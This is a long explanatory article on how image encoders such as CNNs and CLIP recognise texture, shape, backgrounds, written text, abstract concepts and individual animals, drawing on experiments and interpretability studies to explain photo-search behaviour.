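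The cuts themselves caused part of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers copied only the lines of an 8-by-8 grid onto otherwise intact photos, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54%, compared with 7% when they shuffled the squares. The 28% in the table also counts only answers to which the network gave a probability above 50%. Accepting the most probable answer raises it to 36%. Neither effect explains the whole gap between the 28% and the 80% for texture.

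In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the network relied more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which the network recognised with unusually little local shape, and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a distinctive wavy coat, which was one of the categories that depended most on texture.

### What remains of the texture claim

A large drop in accuracy can mean that a model relies heavily on a cue, or that the alteration simply destroyed more of the picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to separate the two. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage that an alteration does is then

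damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for instance, the damage is 0.25. The researchers reduced texture with ordinary blur and disrupted shape by bending the picture smoothly instead of shuffling squares. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from bending, so the networks again seemed to rely more on texture than on shape.

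Equalising the damage may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the researchers also changed the alterations. Even at a single setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under bending. Blur also weakens outlines, and on one of the study's measures of shape, the blurred pictures scored only 57% of the original value. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the chosen alterations, models and photos.

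*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original pictures and found that people often couldn't tell what the textures were meant to be. Viewers scored 0.73 for the shapes but 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers built a new test from 20 categories that people recognise easily, either by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, preferred shape.

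The evidence still supports a modest version of the texture claim, that CNNs trained in the usual way on ImageNet can recognise many things by texture and often rely on it when it conflicts with shape. The experiments don't show that these networks ignore shape or that their design prevents them from learning it. It is still unclear which cue matters more in ordinary photos, because the answer depends on how researchers remove each one.

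For photo search, the results for CLIP are more relevant. In Burgert and colleagues' test, it kept about as much of its accuracy as people did, and in Jiang and colleagues' test it kept 85% under blur and 86% under bending. Training with language may contribute to this. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance made image encoders rely less on texture and more on shape on a small version of ImageNet. But relying heavily on shape wouldn't always help, because two dogs with the same build may differ mainly in their coats.

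### Cows on a beach

A photo's background can influence recognition as much as the object's surface. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial tagging service that labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". A search for "cow" that used only these labels would have missed the beach photo.

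The researchers used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera's background stays nearly the same while the animals change, and no photographer chooses the view. The researchers selected 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a CNN on pictures from ten of them. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten places on other days and at nine new places. The new places had largely the same species as the old ones, in similar proportions.

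| | Errors at familiar places | Errors at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping roughly halved the errors, but the network still made more than twice as many mistakes at new places as at familiar ones, so the background can't be the whole explanation. A new place may also mean a different camera, angle and light, and some of the cameras used infrared at night while others used a white flash. The same problem affects photo apps, whose users take pictures in rooms and gardens that no developer has seen. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these camera-trap images, combining them with pictures from the Serengeti to study changes of region.

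### Does CLIP rely on backgrounds?

CLIP learned from far more varied photos than Beery and colleagues' network did, so it might depend less on any one background. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), using a photo collection called CounterAnimal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains 45 kinds of animal, each photographed on common backgrounds and uncommon ones, such as grass for polar bears. The photos are unedited, which avoids the strange look of pasted pictures. CLIP models recognised the animals reasonably well on common backgrounds but significantly less well on uncommon ones.

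Wang and colleagues found the weakness across CLIP models with different designs and training data, though larger models and better data reduced it. They also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against such cues. That fits how the loss works. If most captions that mention polar bears accompany pictures of snow, then snow helps match photos with captions, and the encoder can lower its loss by using it.

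The comparison with older networks is more contentious. On the project page for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, the researchers wrote that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP, but in the abstract they claimed only that the cues in CounterAnimal have little influence on ImageNet models. The narrower claim is safer because they built CounterAnimal to expose cues that CLIP uses, whereas earlier collections mostly targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Each kind of model may look worse on a test designed around its own mistakes. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of misleading pictures and found CLIP more robust to such cues than ordinary classifiers, but worse with ambiguous words.

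*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't explain all of the drop. Unedited photos do make the cause hard to isolate, because a polar bear on grass may also be further away, dirtier or partly hidden.

Other tests show that context does have some effect. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that when the same cut-out birds were placed on different backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds fell from 88.3% on water to 70.1% on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a CLIP model's accuracy on babies' dummies dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs and correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on a beach. Guessing would give 50%, so the beach background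 seems to have biased it towards "crab".

Newer tests control the backgrounds more tightly. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) combines each of 33 categories, from chimpanzees to dishwashers, with the same set of backgrounds, so no category has an easier set than another. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal to test training meant to make image encoders ignore backgrounds. The researchers train a classifier on pairs of similar animals, each always shown on one kind of background, and then test it with the backgrounds swapped. For instance, if ptarmigans appeared only on snow in training and prairie chickens only on grass, a classifier that had learned only the backgrounds would get every swapped picture wrong.

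### When the background is the answer

Relying on a background cue is sometimes correct. In a photo of a sunset, the glowing sky is what the user wants to find, even if a person stands in front of it. An orange sky is part of what "sunset" means, so if an editor replaced it with a grey one, the picture would no longer show a sunset. Grass is only a shortcut for "dog", because a dog lying on a lawn would still be a dog if the editor replaced the lawn with a carpet.

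The same photo can contain both cues that are part of what the user is searching for and cues that only tend to appear with it. Sunsets also happen away from the sea, so a model that relies on water may miss one in a city and return beach photos taken at noon. But in a search for "dog on the beach", sand is part of the request.

Shortcuts persist because they often work. Suppose a library has 5,000 photos, 200 of them with dogs. If 120 of the dog photos and 480 of the others show grass, then 20% of the grass photos contain a dog, compared with 1.8% of the rest. A model that uses grass as evidence will therefore do better on average than one that guesses. But 80% of the grass photos contain no dog, and 80 of the 200 dog photos show no grass. To find a picture of the dog on a boat, the model has to recognise the animal without that clue.

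A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the encoder missed the animal. *Spurious Feature Eraser* concludes that CLIP learns reliable features as well as shortcuts, and its method tries to correct mistakes by adjusting the text prompt for each test picture. If that can work, part of the problem is how the model matches words to the picture.

### FactorAtlas: separating the picture from the words

Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, measured this difference directly. For each distinction, they compared its visual discriminability in the image embeddings with its linguistic addressability through written queries. Their test collection, FactorAtlas, consists of computer-rendered objects in 8 shapes, 12 colours and 10 surface patterns. The software drew every combination in 24 versions with different positions, viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, which makes

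8 × 12 × 10 × 24 = 23,040 images

The collection contains every combination equally often, so a model can't use colour or shape to recognise stripes the way it might use grass to recognise a dog.

The researchers tested seven models from the CLIP and SigLIP families without retraining them. For each property, such as "striped", they made two queries. The text query averaged the embeddings of three short phrases, such as "a striped surface". The image query averaged the embeddings of labelled pictures of striped objects. These pictures came from four of the twelve combinations of lighting, background and other conditions. The researchers used two more combinations to choose settings and the remaining six for testing.

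In the first test, each model had to match a picture to one of ten patterns, twelve colours or eight shapes. Averaged over the seven models, the pattern was correct 90.7% of the time with image queries and 59.8% with text queries. For colours, the figures were 83.5% and 59.9%, and for shapes 81.5% and 67.8%. The image embeddings therefore contained distinctions that text queries often missed.

In an actual search, where the query is fixed and the model ranks all the pictures, the image queries had much less of an advantage. With the base version of SigLIP 2, they reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.649 for patterns, compared with 0.635 for text. A likely reason is that the average of many striped pictures also contains whatever all the pictures have in common. If m stands for this common part and e for what is special about stripes, the score of a picture x is

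x · (m + e) = x · m + x · e

When the model compares ten patterns for one picture, x · m is the same for every pattern, so it doesn't affect the result. But x · m varies from picture to picture, so when the model ranks thousands of pictures for one pattern, a picture can rank high just because it is typical of the collection.

### Shifting a query along a visual contrast

Jeon and colleagues remove the common part by subtraction. Let μ(v) be the average image embedding for the property v, rescaled to length 1. The contrast between v and its alternatives is

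Δ(v) = μ(v) − average of μ(u) over all other values u

For "striped", this is the average of the striped pictures minus the average of the plain, dotted, chequered and other patterns. Dividing Δ(v) by its length gives a direction d(v). The method then adds some of this direction to the embedding q of the written query:

q′ = (q + α d(v)) / |q + α d(v)|

The number α sets the size of the shift. The researchers chose one α for all patterns, one for all colours and one for all shapes, using pictures they kept out of the final test.

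If a query has a similarity of only 0.1 to the direction for stripes, setting α = 0.7 raises it to (0.1 + 0.7) / √(1 + 0.49 + 0.14), or about 0.63, while the new query keeps a similarity of 0.84 to the original words. The researchers prove that such a shift never reduces how much more similar the query is to the average striped picture than to the average of the alternatives. The proof doesn't cover individual pictures, so they still have to test whether searches improve.

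They improved for all three kinds of property in each of the seven models. The table gives the average mAP.

| | Original text query | Shifted query |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0.567 | 0.862 |
| Colour | 0.619 | 0.786 |
| Shape | 0.660 | 0.803 |

The results varied widely between words. Before the shift, "checkered" already had a nearly perfect average precision of 0.975. "Speckled" scored 0.077, below the roughly 0.1 expected from a random order, and rose to 0.547 after the shift. "Plain" rose from 0.227 to 0.770. People seldom mention in a caption that a surface has no pattern, which may be why the models connected "plain" so poorly with what they had encoded. Only "teal" got worse, falling slightly from 0.606 to 0.594.

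The shift also helped with queries that combined a pattern, a colour and a shape. The researchers scored each property separately and added the scores. In sets of 960 pictures with exactly one correct match, that match ranked first 71.1% of the time, up from 35.7%. Each picture contained only one object, so this test doesn't show whether a model can tell which of two objects is red.

### Is it really the words?

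Changing the wording alone didn't close the gap. Adding synonyms such as "banded" for "striped" and "polka dotted" for "dotted" lowered SigLIP 2's mAP for patterns from 0.635 to 0.512. With different sentence templates, mAP ranged from 0.501 to 0.629 before the shift and from about 0.87 to 0.88 after it. The problem therefore lies mainly in the connection the model has learned between words and pictures, and users can't be expected to fix it by rephrasing.

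Moving the query towards the average striped picture, without subtracting the alternatives, raised the average mAP for patterns to only 0.689. Using the contrast for a different pattern made the results much worse. The researchers also faded the patterns until the objects were plain. At a tenth of the original strength, SigLIP 2 still reached 0.659 with shifted queries, against 0.416 with the original ones. Once the patterns were gone, both scored 0.1, the level of chance, because the shift can only use a difference that the image embeddings contain.

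A single correction for many words helped less, apparently because some words need their own. The researchers trained a matrix that transforms every text embedding, much as LABCLIP does. Even with a separate matrix for each kind of property, average mAP rose only from 0.616 to 0.716, compared with 0.817 for the individual shifts. Results for colours got worse.

These corrections require labelled pictures, so a shifted query is no longer zero-shot. The full experiment used 768 pictures per pattern. With that many, adding the words to the visual direction raised SigLIP 2's score for patterns only from 0.870 to 0.878. The words helped much more with one picture per pattern, raising the score from 0.372 to 0.672. Across patterns, colours and shapes, 32 pictures per value gave about 81% of the full improvement.

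The comparison between words and pictures is also somewhat uneven. The image queries came from the same rendering software as the test pictures, while the text encoder received only a few words and no information about the style of the images. Part of the gap may come from this difference rather than from the text encoder representing "speckled" poorly. Neither explanation involves a fault in the image encoder, which may have recorded the difference accurately even when a search fails. A developer who assumes the image encoder is at fault might retrain it when a better query embedding would have been enough. Like LABCLIP, the shift changes only the query, and an app could calculate it in advance for common search words.

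### From rendered objects to photographs

Because rendered images, such as a cone with a brick pattern, differ greatly from holiday photos, Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiment on five sets of real photographs. They estimated new contrasts from labelled photos in each set. The figures are again averages over the seven models.

| Photographs | Original text query (mAP) | Shifted query (mAP) |
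|---|---|---|
| 47 kinds of texture | 0.526 | 0.760 |
| Patterns on clothes | 0.581 | 0.762 |
| Metal, stone and wood | 0.624 | 0.860 |
| Lengths of dresses | 0.262 | 0.369 |
| Materials of shoes | 0.639 | 0.697 |

The improvement was therefore not limited to rendered images, though its size varied widely. One of the seven models did not improve on shoes, a set of only 96 products. Dress lengths remained hard to find even after the shift. The image embeddings may not clearly separate "midi" from "below the knee", and the labels describe neighbouring lengths.

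In a stricter test, the researchers took the contrasts for plain, striped, chequered and dotted surfaces from the rendered objects and applied them to photos of clothes, without using those photos to adjust the contrasts. The average mAP rose from 0.583 to 0.719. All seven models improved on average, but only 20 of the 28 combinations of model and pattern did. The embeddings of a rendered striped cube and a striped shirt therefore have something in common, although the match isn't reliable for every pattern.

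The photographs were still easier to search than a private library. The researchers cropped the clothing photos to the garment and the material photos to the relevant object, whereas a striped towel may fill only a corner of a beach photo. They also knew the list of alternatives in advance. Someone who types "striped" into a photo app may be looking for a shirt, a cat or a tent, and the app has to choose which alternatives to compare "striped" with.

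None of the tests included sunsets, meals or individual pets. A developer could build a contrast between labelled sunsets and sunrises in the same way, but the results on faded patterns suggest that the shift would help little when two photos look as alike as a sunset and a sunrise often do. The shift is more promising for "speckled", because the speckles are clearly visible and the encoder captures them.

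## Evidence from inside the network

Experiments with altered pictures compare a model's inputs with its outputs. To learn how an encoder gets from a low sun and an orange sky to an embedding near "sunset", researchers have to look at the numbers it computes in between. Each layer of the encoder turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. A concept may appear in any layer and in several forms.

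### Units, directions, features and interventions

The simplest evidence comes from a single unit, or neuron, which is one number in one layer. Researchers run thousands of pictures through the encoder and check which ones make that number large. If the top pictures all show sunsets, the unit's activity correlates with sunsets. But the unit may be responding to the colour orange rather than sunsets, and later layers may not use the unit's output.

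A concept can also correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of many units. For example, Koishigarina and colleagues used classifiers based on such directions to read an object's colour from CLIP's image embeddings. Such a classifier shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Sparse features are directions that software finds without labels. The software learns a large set of them, only a few of which are active for any one picture. Researchers hope this will give each feature a single meaning. They then name a feature after the pictures that activate it, so the name is also based on a correlation.

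Showing that a unit, direction or feature causes the model's answer requires an intervention. Researchers switch it off or disturb it while the encoder processes a picture, then check whether the answer changes. Any large disturbance can impair the model, so they also need a control, such as disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features. They can also add a direction and check whether the concept appears in the output.

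### Multimodal neurons and the apple labelled "iPod"

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some single units in CLIP's image encoder respond to a subject in photos, drawings and writing. One responds to photos of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that respond to photos and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

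The researchers examined 50 units from one late layer and judged that 76% had a clear meaning. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. Some units respond to a season, a day or a historical era. A "morning" unit also responds, more weakly, to pictures of breakfast. That association could help a search for breakfast photos, but it could also lead the model to treat a breakfast served at noon as a morning scene.

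Many subjects have no unit of their own. Goh and colleagues found that combinations of units represent most of the people CLIP recognises. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that CLIP can often recognise photos taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that a direction or a more complicated pattern holds the information. An encoder may therefore recognise sunsets even if a search finds no "sunset" unit.

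Because some units respond both to objects and to written words, text in a picture can mislead the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known example, an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives another example, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to the picture, and one of its units responds both to piggy banks and to "$$$". But changing the picture changes many units at once, so these examples don't prove that any particular unit caused the mistake.

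Researchers call such pictures typographic attacks, though text also appears in ordinary photos, on shop signs, menus and printed T-shirts. *SCAM* (2025) measured the effect on many models. The table shows the accuracy of five large ones on photos with and without misleading text.

| Model | Without misleading text | With misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, higher resolution | 99.2% | 33.9% |
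| MetaCLIP (400 million pairs) | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 99.6% | 86.5% |

*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the same problem in household robots, reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 99 models in the test. The weakness has therefore persisted, but its size varies a lot. SigLIP differs from the others in both its loss function and its training data, so the table can't show which of the two helped. The higher-resolution version of OpenAI's CLIP may have done worse than the standard one because the words are more legible at higher resolution.

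### Giving directions a name

Single units are hard to interpret when they respond to unrelated things. One of CLIP's units, for example, responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Researchers have therefore turned to directions, which they can choose in advance or find with software.

Ozdemir and colleagues chose them in advance. Their method starts from the text embeddings of thousands of short phrases, such as "has feathers", and treats each as a direction. It measures how far a photo and a category name point in each direction, multiplies the two values, and adds up the products:

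score = Σⱼ (photo's value for concept j) × (category's value for concept j)

Each product measures how much a concept contributed to the score. Training then adjusts the directions so that the new scores give nearly the same answers as CLIP's original scores. On 100 ImageNet categories, the method lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with CLIP and 0.2 points with SigLIP. On all 1,000 categories, accuracy with CLIP fell from 53.0% to 48.1%.

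The explanation is exact for the new score, but it doesn't prove that CLIP itself uses those concepts. When the researchers gave much more weight to reproducing CLIP's answers, accuracy rose slightly, but concepts unrelated to the picture began to appear in the explanations. So directions can reproduce a model's answers without meaning what their names suggest.

A sparse autoencoder discovers directions instead. It turns a list x of numbers from inside the encoder into a much longer list z, keeps only the few largest entries, and tries to reconstruct x from them:

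z = largest k entries of (W₁x + b₁), with the others set to 0

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂ to make |x − x̂|² small. Each entry of z is a feature. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applied this method to several CLIP encoders and scored how strongly each feature depends on its context in the picture, because features with similar meanings can draw on different amounts of the scene. A feature for sunsets would presumably use more of the frame than one for a dog's ear.

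### Switching off the route for written text

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to find out how written words reach CLIP's embedding. Most current encoders are vision transformers, whose layers each contain several attention heads. A head moves information between patches of the picture, and from the patches to the class token, the list of numbers for the whole picture. The researchers learned a separate set of features for each head in the last fifth of the layers.

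The researchers then looked for heads that mainly process text. For each feature, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the pictures that activate it. Pictures that activate a "mallard" feature look alike, so their average similarity is high. The average is low for a text feature, because the pictures that activate it may have nothing in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". They also checked directly whether each feature drew on the image patches that contained text.

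The researchers stopped information flowing from the patches to the class token in the heads they had identified. They tested this on five CLIP models, using four collections of pictures with misleading text. On average, the models recognised the object in 46 to 58% of the pictures before the change and 70 to 82% after it, depending on the collection. On ordinary photos, accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 80.5% or 81.1%, depending on how the researchers chose the heads. General damage to the models would have lowered accuracy on both kinds of picture, so these heads evidently carry much of the misleading signal. The encoder had also kept enough information about the object to recognise it without that signal.

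Other work supports this. *Dyslexify* (2025) had already located and suppressed parts of CLIP that respond to text, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also made five CLIP models more robust to typographic attacks while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. In a photo app, though, suppressing text changes the image embeddings, so the app would have to process the whole library again. It could also hide photos from a user who searches for the name on a shop sign. Liu and colleagues' more selective version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong, which reduced the loss on ordinary photos to 0.2 or 0.3 points but also weakened the protection.

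### From fire to "angry"

Text is visible in a picture, but an idea such as anger has no fixed appearance, and training captions contain far fewer abstract words than concrete ones. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* that encoders recognise such ideas through concrete things that stand for them. Linguists call this metonymy, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. For example, an icon can suggest "angry" by showing a face, fire and some reddish colours.

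To test this, the researchers took words from a database in which people had rated how concrete each word is and how easy it is to picture. They kept 1,355 concepts that are fairly abstract but still possible to picture. "Chemistry" qualifies because test tubes can represent it, while "dog" is too concrete and "truth" too hard to picture. They collected 269,610 icons for these concepts, about 200 each, and used a language model to list what each icon shows and sort the items into visual properties (such as colours and shapes), objects, abstract ideas and written text.

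People then checked a sample. They rated the match between icon and concept at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for random pairings. Out of ten items listed for an icon, they found an average of 0.68 missing from the picture, compared with 8.36 when the list was random.

The researchers chose 3,000 icons for the main analysis. A third did not include the concept's written name, a third consisted mainly of the name, and a third combined the name with pictures. CLIP ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the icons.

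#### How a transcoder works

Besides attention heads, each layer of a vision transformer contains a small network called an MLP. In the models Ding and colleagues studied, the MLP turns a list of 768 numbers into a new list of the same length. Each number mixes many concepts, so it is hard to tell which part of the input led to which part of the output.

A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP that does the same job with sparse features. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input x, it learns to predict the MLP's output:

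|MLP(x) − (W₂z + b₂)|² should be small

Here z has 49,152 entries, and the transcoder keeps the 1,024 largest. A transcoder's features imitate a step of the network's calculation, instead of describing the numbers at one point as an autoencoder's do, so researchers can follow the effect of one feature on later ones. The imitation was fairly close, since accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9% when the researchers replaced all twelve of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders.

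They then traced each answer backwards. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

contribution = (activity of s) × (change in t per unit change in s)

Suppose a fire feature contributes 0.6 to the score for "angry" and a face feature contributes 0.2. If nothing else contributes, fire gets 75% of the credit and the face 25%. The method then divides each share among the features that activated the fire or face feature, perhaps "red" or "round". The resulting network contained 162 features per icon on average.

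#### What the routes look like

Visual properties such as colour and shape were the largest category in every layer, but the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually with depth. Some routes contained almost only visual properties, and others ran mainly through objects. One route led from "snowflake" and "white" to "merry". Routes therefore tend to run from colour to object to idea, but they do not always follow that order.

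People also judged 300 of the strongest links between a concrete item and a concept. Among the links on which a majority agreed, the most common kind was metonymic (45.6%), meaning that the item was a specific cue from the same situation. Another 21.3% were literal, and 7.7% rested on convention or comparison. In total, the item had a specific relation to the concept in 74.6% of these links, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs.

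How much a concrete item mattered to a concept inside CLIP was only weakly related to how often their names appeared together in training captions, with an average correlation of about 0.07. Ding and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence in captions can't explain the routes. But CLIP also learns from the pictures. Someone who posts a picture of a flaming face with the caption "so angry today" has no reason to mention the fire, so CLIP could learn to link fire with anger from many such posts, even if the two words never appeared together.

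#### Disturbing the routes

The feature names are based on correlations with the icon descriptions, so the researchers also tested whether the routes affect the answer. They added random noise to the features on the strongest routes. At one noise level, disturbing features that carried half the credit reduced the probability of the right concept by a factor of more than seven. At the highest level, the typical reduction ranged from about fourfold to thirtyfold, depending on how much of the route they disturbed. Disturbing the same number of random features outside the routes reduced the probability by less than 1%. This control is imperfect because about 95% of the features are inactive for any given icon, so many of the random ones may have had little influence anyway.

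In a second test, the researchers kept the features on the traced routes and disrupted all the others. CLIP's score for the concept almost disappeared, so the routes aren't enough on their own. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought back half of the score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. When the researchers kept a random set of features instead of the traced routes, restoring the same 4% brought back less than a quarter of the score.

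These results are good evidence that the routes as a whole help cause the answer. They are weaker evidence for the role of the fire feature, because the noise also affected features for colours and shapes. A more direct test would switch off only the fire feature and check whether the score for "angry" falls while the scores for unrelated concepts stay the same.

#### The route through written text

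In CLIP, icons that consisted mainly of the concept's name produced a clearly separate group of routes, which began with simple visual properties and ended in features for text. For example, the route to "bang" ran from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" to "font". This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that certain heads carry written words.

DINOv2 showed much weaker text routes. It has no text encoder, so the researchers used the average embedding of a concept's icons in place of its name. Otherwise, DINOv2 followed much the same pattern as CLIP, with visual properties dominant and objects and ideas becoming more prominent through the layers. Since DINOv2 learned from images alone, captions don't seem necessary for that pattern, but they probably explain why CLIP is so sensitive to written words.

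### How far icons stand in for photographs

Designers draw icons to convey an idea at a glance, usually with a familiar symbol and no background. Family photos rarely contain such symbols, such as flames around an angry face. Photos can also suggest the same idea in very different ways. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025), a survey of abstract concepts in video, gives the example of violence, which both police brutality and a Renaissance painting can represent. One object can also suggest several ideas, as a fire can suggest anger, danger or a cosy evening.

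In *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts* (2024), Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli measured how closely images of the same noun group together. They collected images for about 500 abstract and 500 concrete nouns from Bing and Flickr. For each image, they found the most similar other images and counted how many belonged to the same noun. The table gives the results for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

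| Images | Abstract nouns | Concrete nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, up to 25 per noun | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Flickr, up to 25 per noun | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Flickr, up to 500 per noun | 2.3% | 6.6% |

With 25 images for each of roughly 1,000 nouns, random choice would give about 0.1%, so even the abstract nouns formed groups, though weak ones. Ding and colleagues likewise describe earlier work that found a weak but real structure among images of abstract nouns. The Flickr results are probably closer to what a private library would show, because users upload those photos for their own reasons. Even concrete nouns grouped poorly in the Flickr results.

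Tater and colleagues say the variety arises because words have several senses, objects appear in different surroundings, people picture the same idea differently, and films and television series use ordinary words as titles. Some ideas, such as "intention", are so hard to depict that people often write the word into the image. CLIP could find such an image by its text, but few holiday photos contain text that names their theme.

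These weak groups are compatible with the 74.3% on icons because the tests differed. CLIP compared concept names with icons drawn to express them, whereas Tater and colleagues compared images only with each other, using a different encoder. Still, the two results suggest that success with icons is a poor guide to how well a search for "freedom" would work in a photo library.

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's internal numbers for photographs with and without a concept, then added this average to those numbers while the model processed another photograph. The intervention succeeded if the model named the concept. Averaged over six models, each at its most responsive layer, it succeeded 59% of the time for objects, 75% for emotions and 25% for abstract concepts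 such as justice.

Emotions may therefore be easier than other abstract ideas, perhaps because faces and scenes give consistent clues, so "angry" may be a favourable example. The effects for abstract concepts were also spread over more layers than for objects, so a change at one layer may have been too small. The low figure could also reflect the method, because averaging very different photos of justice may not produce a useful direction. Deng and colleagues changed the models that write the answers rather than a CLIP-type encoder, so their figures don't directly predict search results.

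### Do models and people find the same pictures similar?

Even an encoder with clear features can arrange pictures differently from how people do. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) compared the two using human similarity judgements, which are often collected by showing people three pictures and asking them to choose the odd one out. People's concepts form a hierarchy, from fine distinctions such as two breeds of dog to broad ones such as animals and tools, and the paper found that image models don't capture all of these levels well.

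In one study, researchers trained a model to imitate human judgements, then used it to adjust the embeddings of several existing image models. The adjusted models agreed better with people at different levels of the category hierarchy and did better on various other tasks, including some that used pictures unlike their training data. This suggests that the arrangement of the embeddings matters, but it doesn't show which features caused the improvement.

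People's judgements also depend on what they are looking for. Tater and colleagues cite research in which a user may want pictures that match in colour, texture or a particular object. Even strong CLIP models had trouble adapting to these differences in that research. An encoder that matches people's average judgement may still put a photo in the wrong group for a particular search.

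## Experiments on recognising one particular dog

To find photos of "my dog", the encoder has to keep small differences between dogs, such as a notch in an ear, and ignore large differences in pose, light and background. For example, it has to group a photo of the owner's West Highland terrier on a lawn with one of the same dog wrapped in a towel, and exclude a photo of another West Highland terrier on a lawn, even though the two lawn photos look more alike to most people.

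### Why knowing what dogs look like isn't enough

Training on categories makes it harder to recognise one particular dog. A classifier's loss is lowest when every dog photo scores high for "dog", so a feature that separates one dog from another doesn't help, and it does harm if it makes an unusual dog score lower. Training on breeds preserves the differences between breeds but not those within a breed. CLIP's training favours keeping details slightly more, because captions contain more than categories, but a caption like "Our dog on the lawn" fits thousands of dogs and leaves out details such as a notched ear.

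Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025), in *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK*, found this problem while testing image generators meant to draw a user's own pet. Given photos of a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head, the generators drew beagles without the spot, and CLIP still rated the drawings as very similar to the original. The researchers then tested encoders on real photos of cows, zebras, tigers, giraffes and leopards. Each search used a photo of one animal to rank about 100 photos of ten animals of the same species. The mean average precision was 0.485 with CLIP, 0.516 with DINOv2 and 0.803 with MiewID, an encoder trained to tell individual animals apart. A random order would score about 0.14, so the general encoders retain some information about individuals. However, these species have bold spots and stripes, and a plain white terrier has far fewer visible features to distinguish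 it.

### Treating every dog as its own category

An encoder can learn to distinguish individual animals if it is trained to do so. For *PetFace*, Shinoda and Shiohara (2024) collected about a million face photos of 257,484 animals from the websites of pet shops and adoption services. They trained a network to classify the photos with one category per animal (46,755 categories for dogs alone). After training, they compared photos by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which also works for dogs that were not in the training data.

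ArcFace, the training method that did best on average, makes the task deliberately harder. The network keeps a reference direction for each dog and tries to give every photo a small angle θ to its own dog's direction. An ordinary classifier of this kind would score the right dog by cos θ, but ArcFace uses

cos(θ + m)

where m is a fixed margin. Suppose a photo lies 40° from its own dog's direction and 60° from that of a similar dog. The ordinary scores are 0.77 and 0.50, so the photo is already on the right side. With a margin of 30°, the right dog's score drops to cos 70°, or 0.34, and training keeps pulling the photo towards its own dog until the gap is much wider.

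Shinoda and Shiohara tested whether the encoders could tell if two photos showed the same animal. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random pair showing the same dog scores higher than a random pair showing two different dogs. Guessing gives 50%. They then repeated the test with both dogs in each pair from the same breed, for ten breeds including chihuahuas, golden retrievers and toy poodles.

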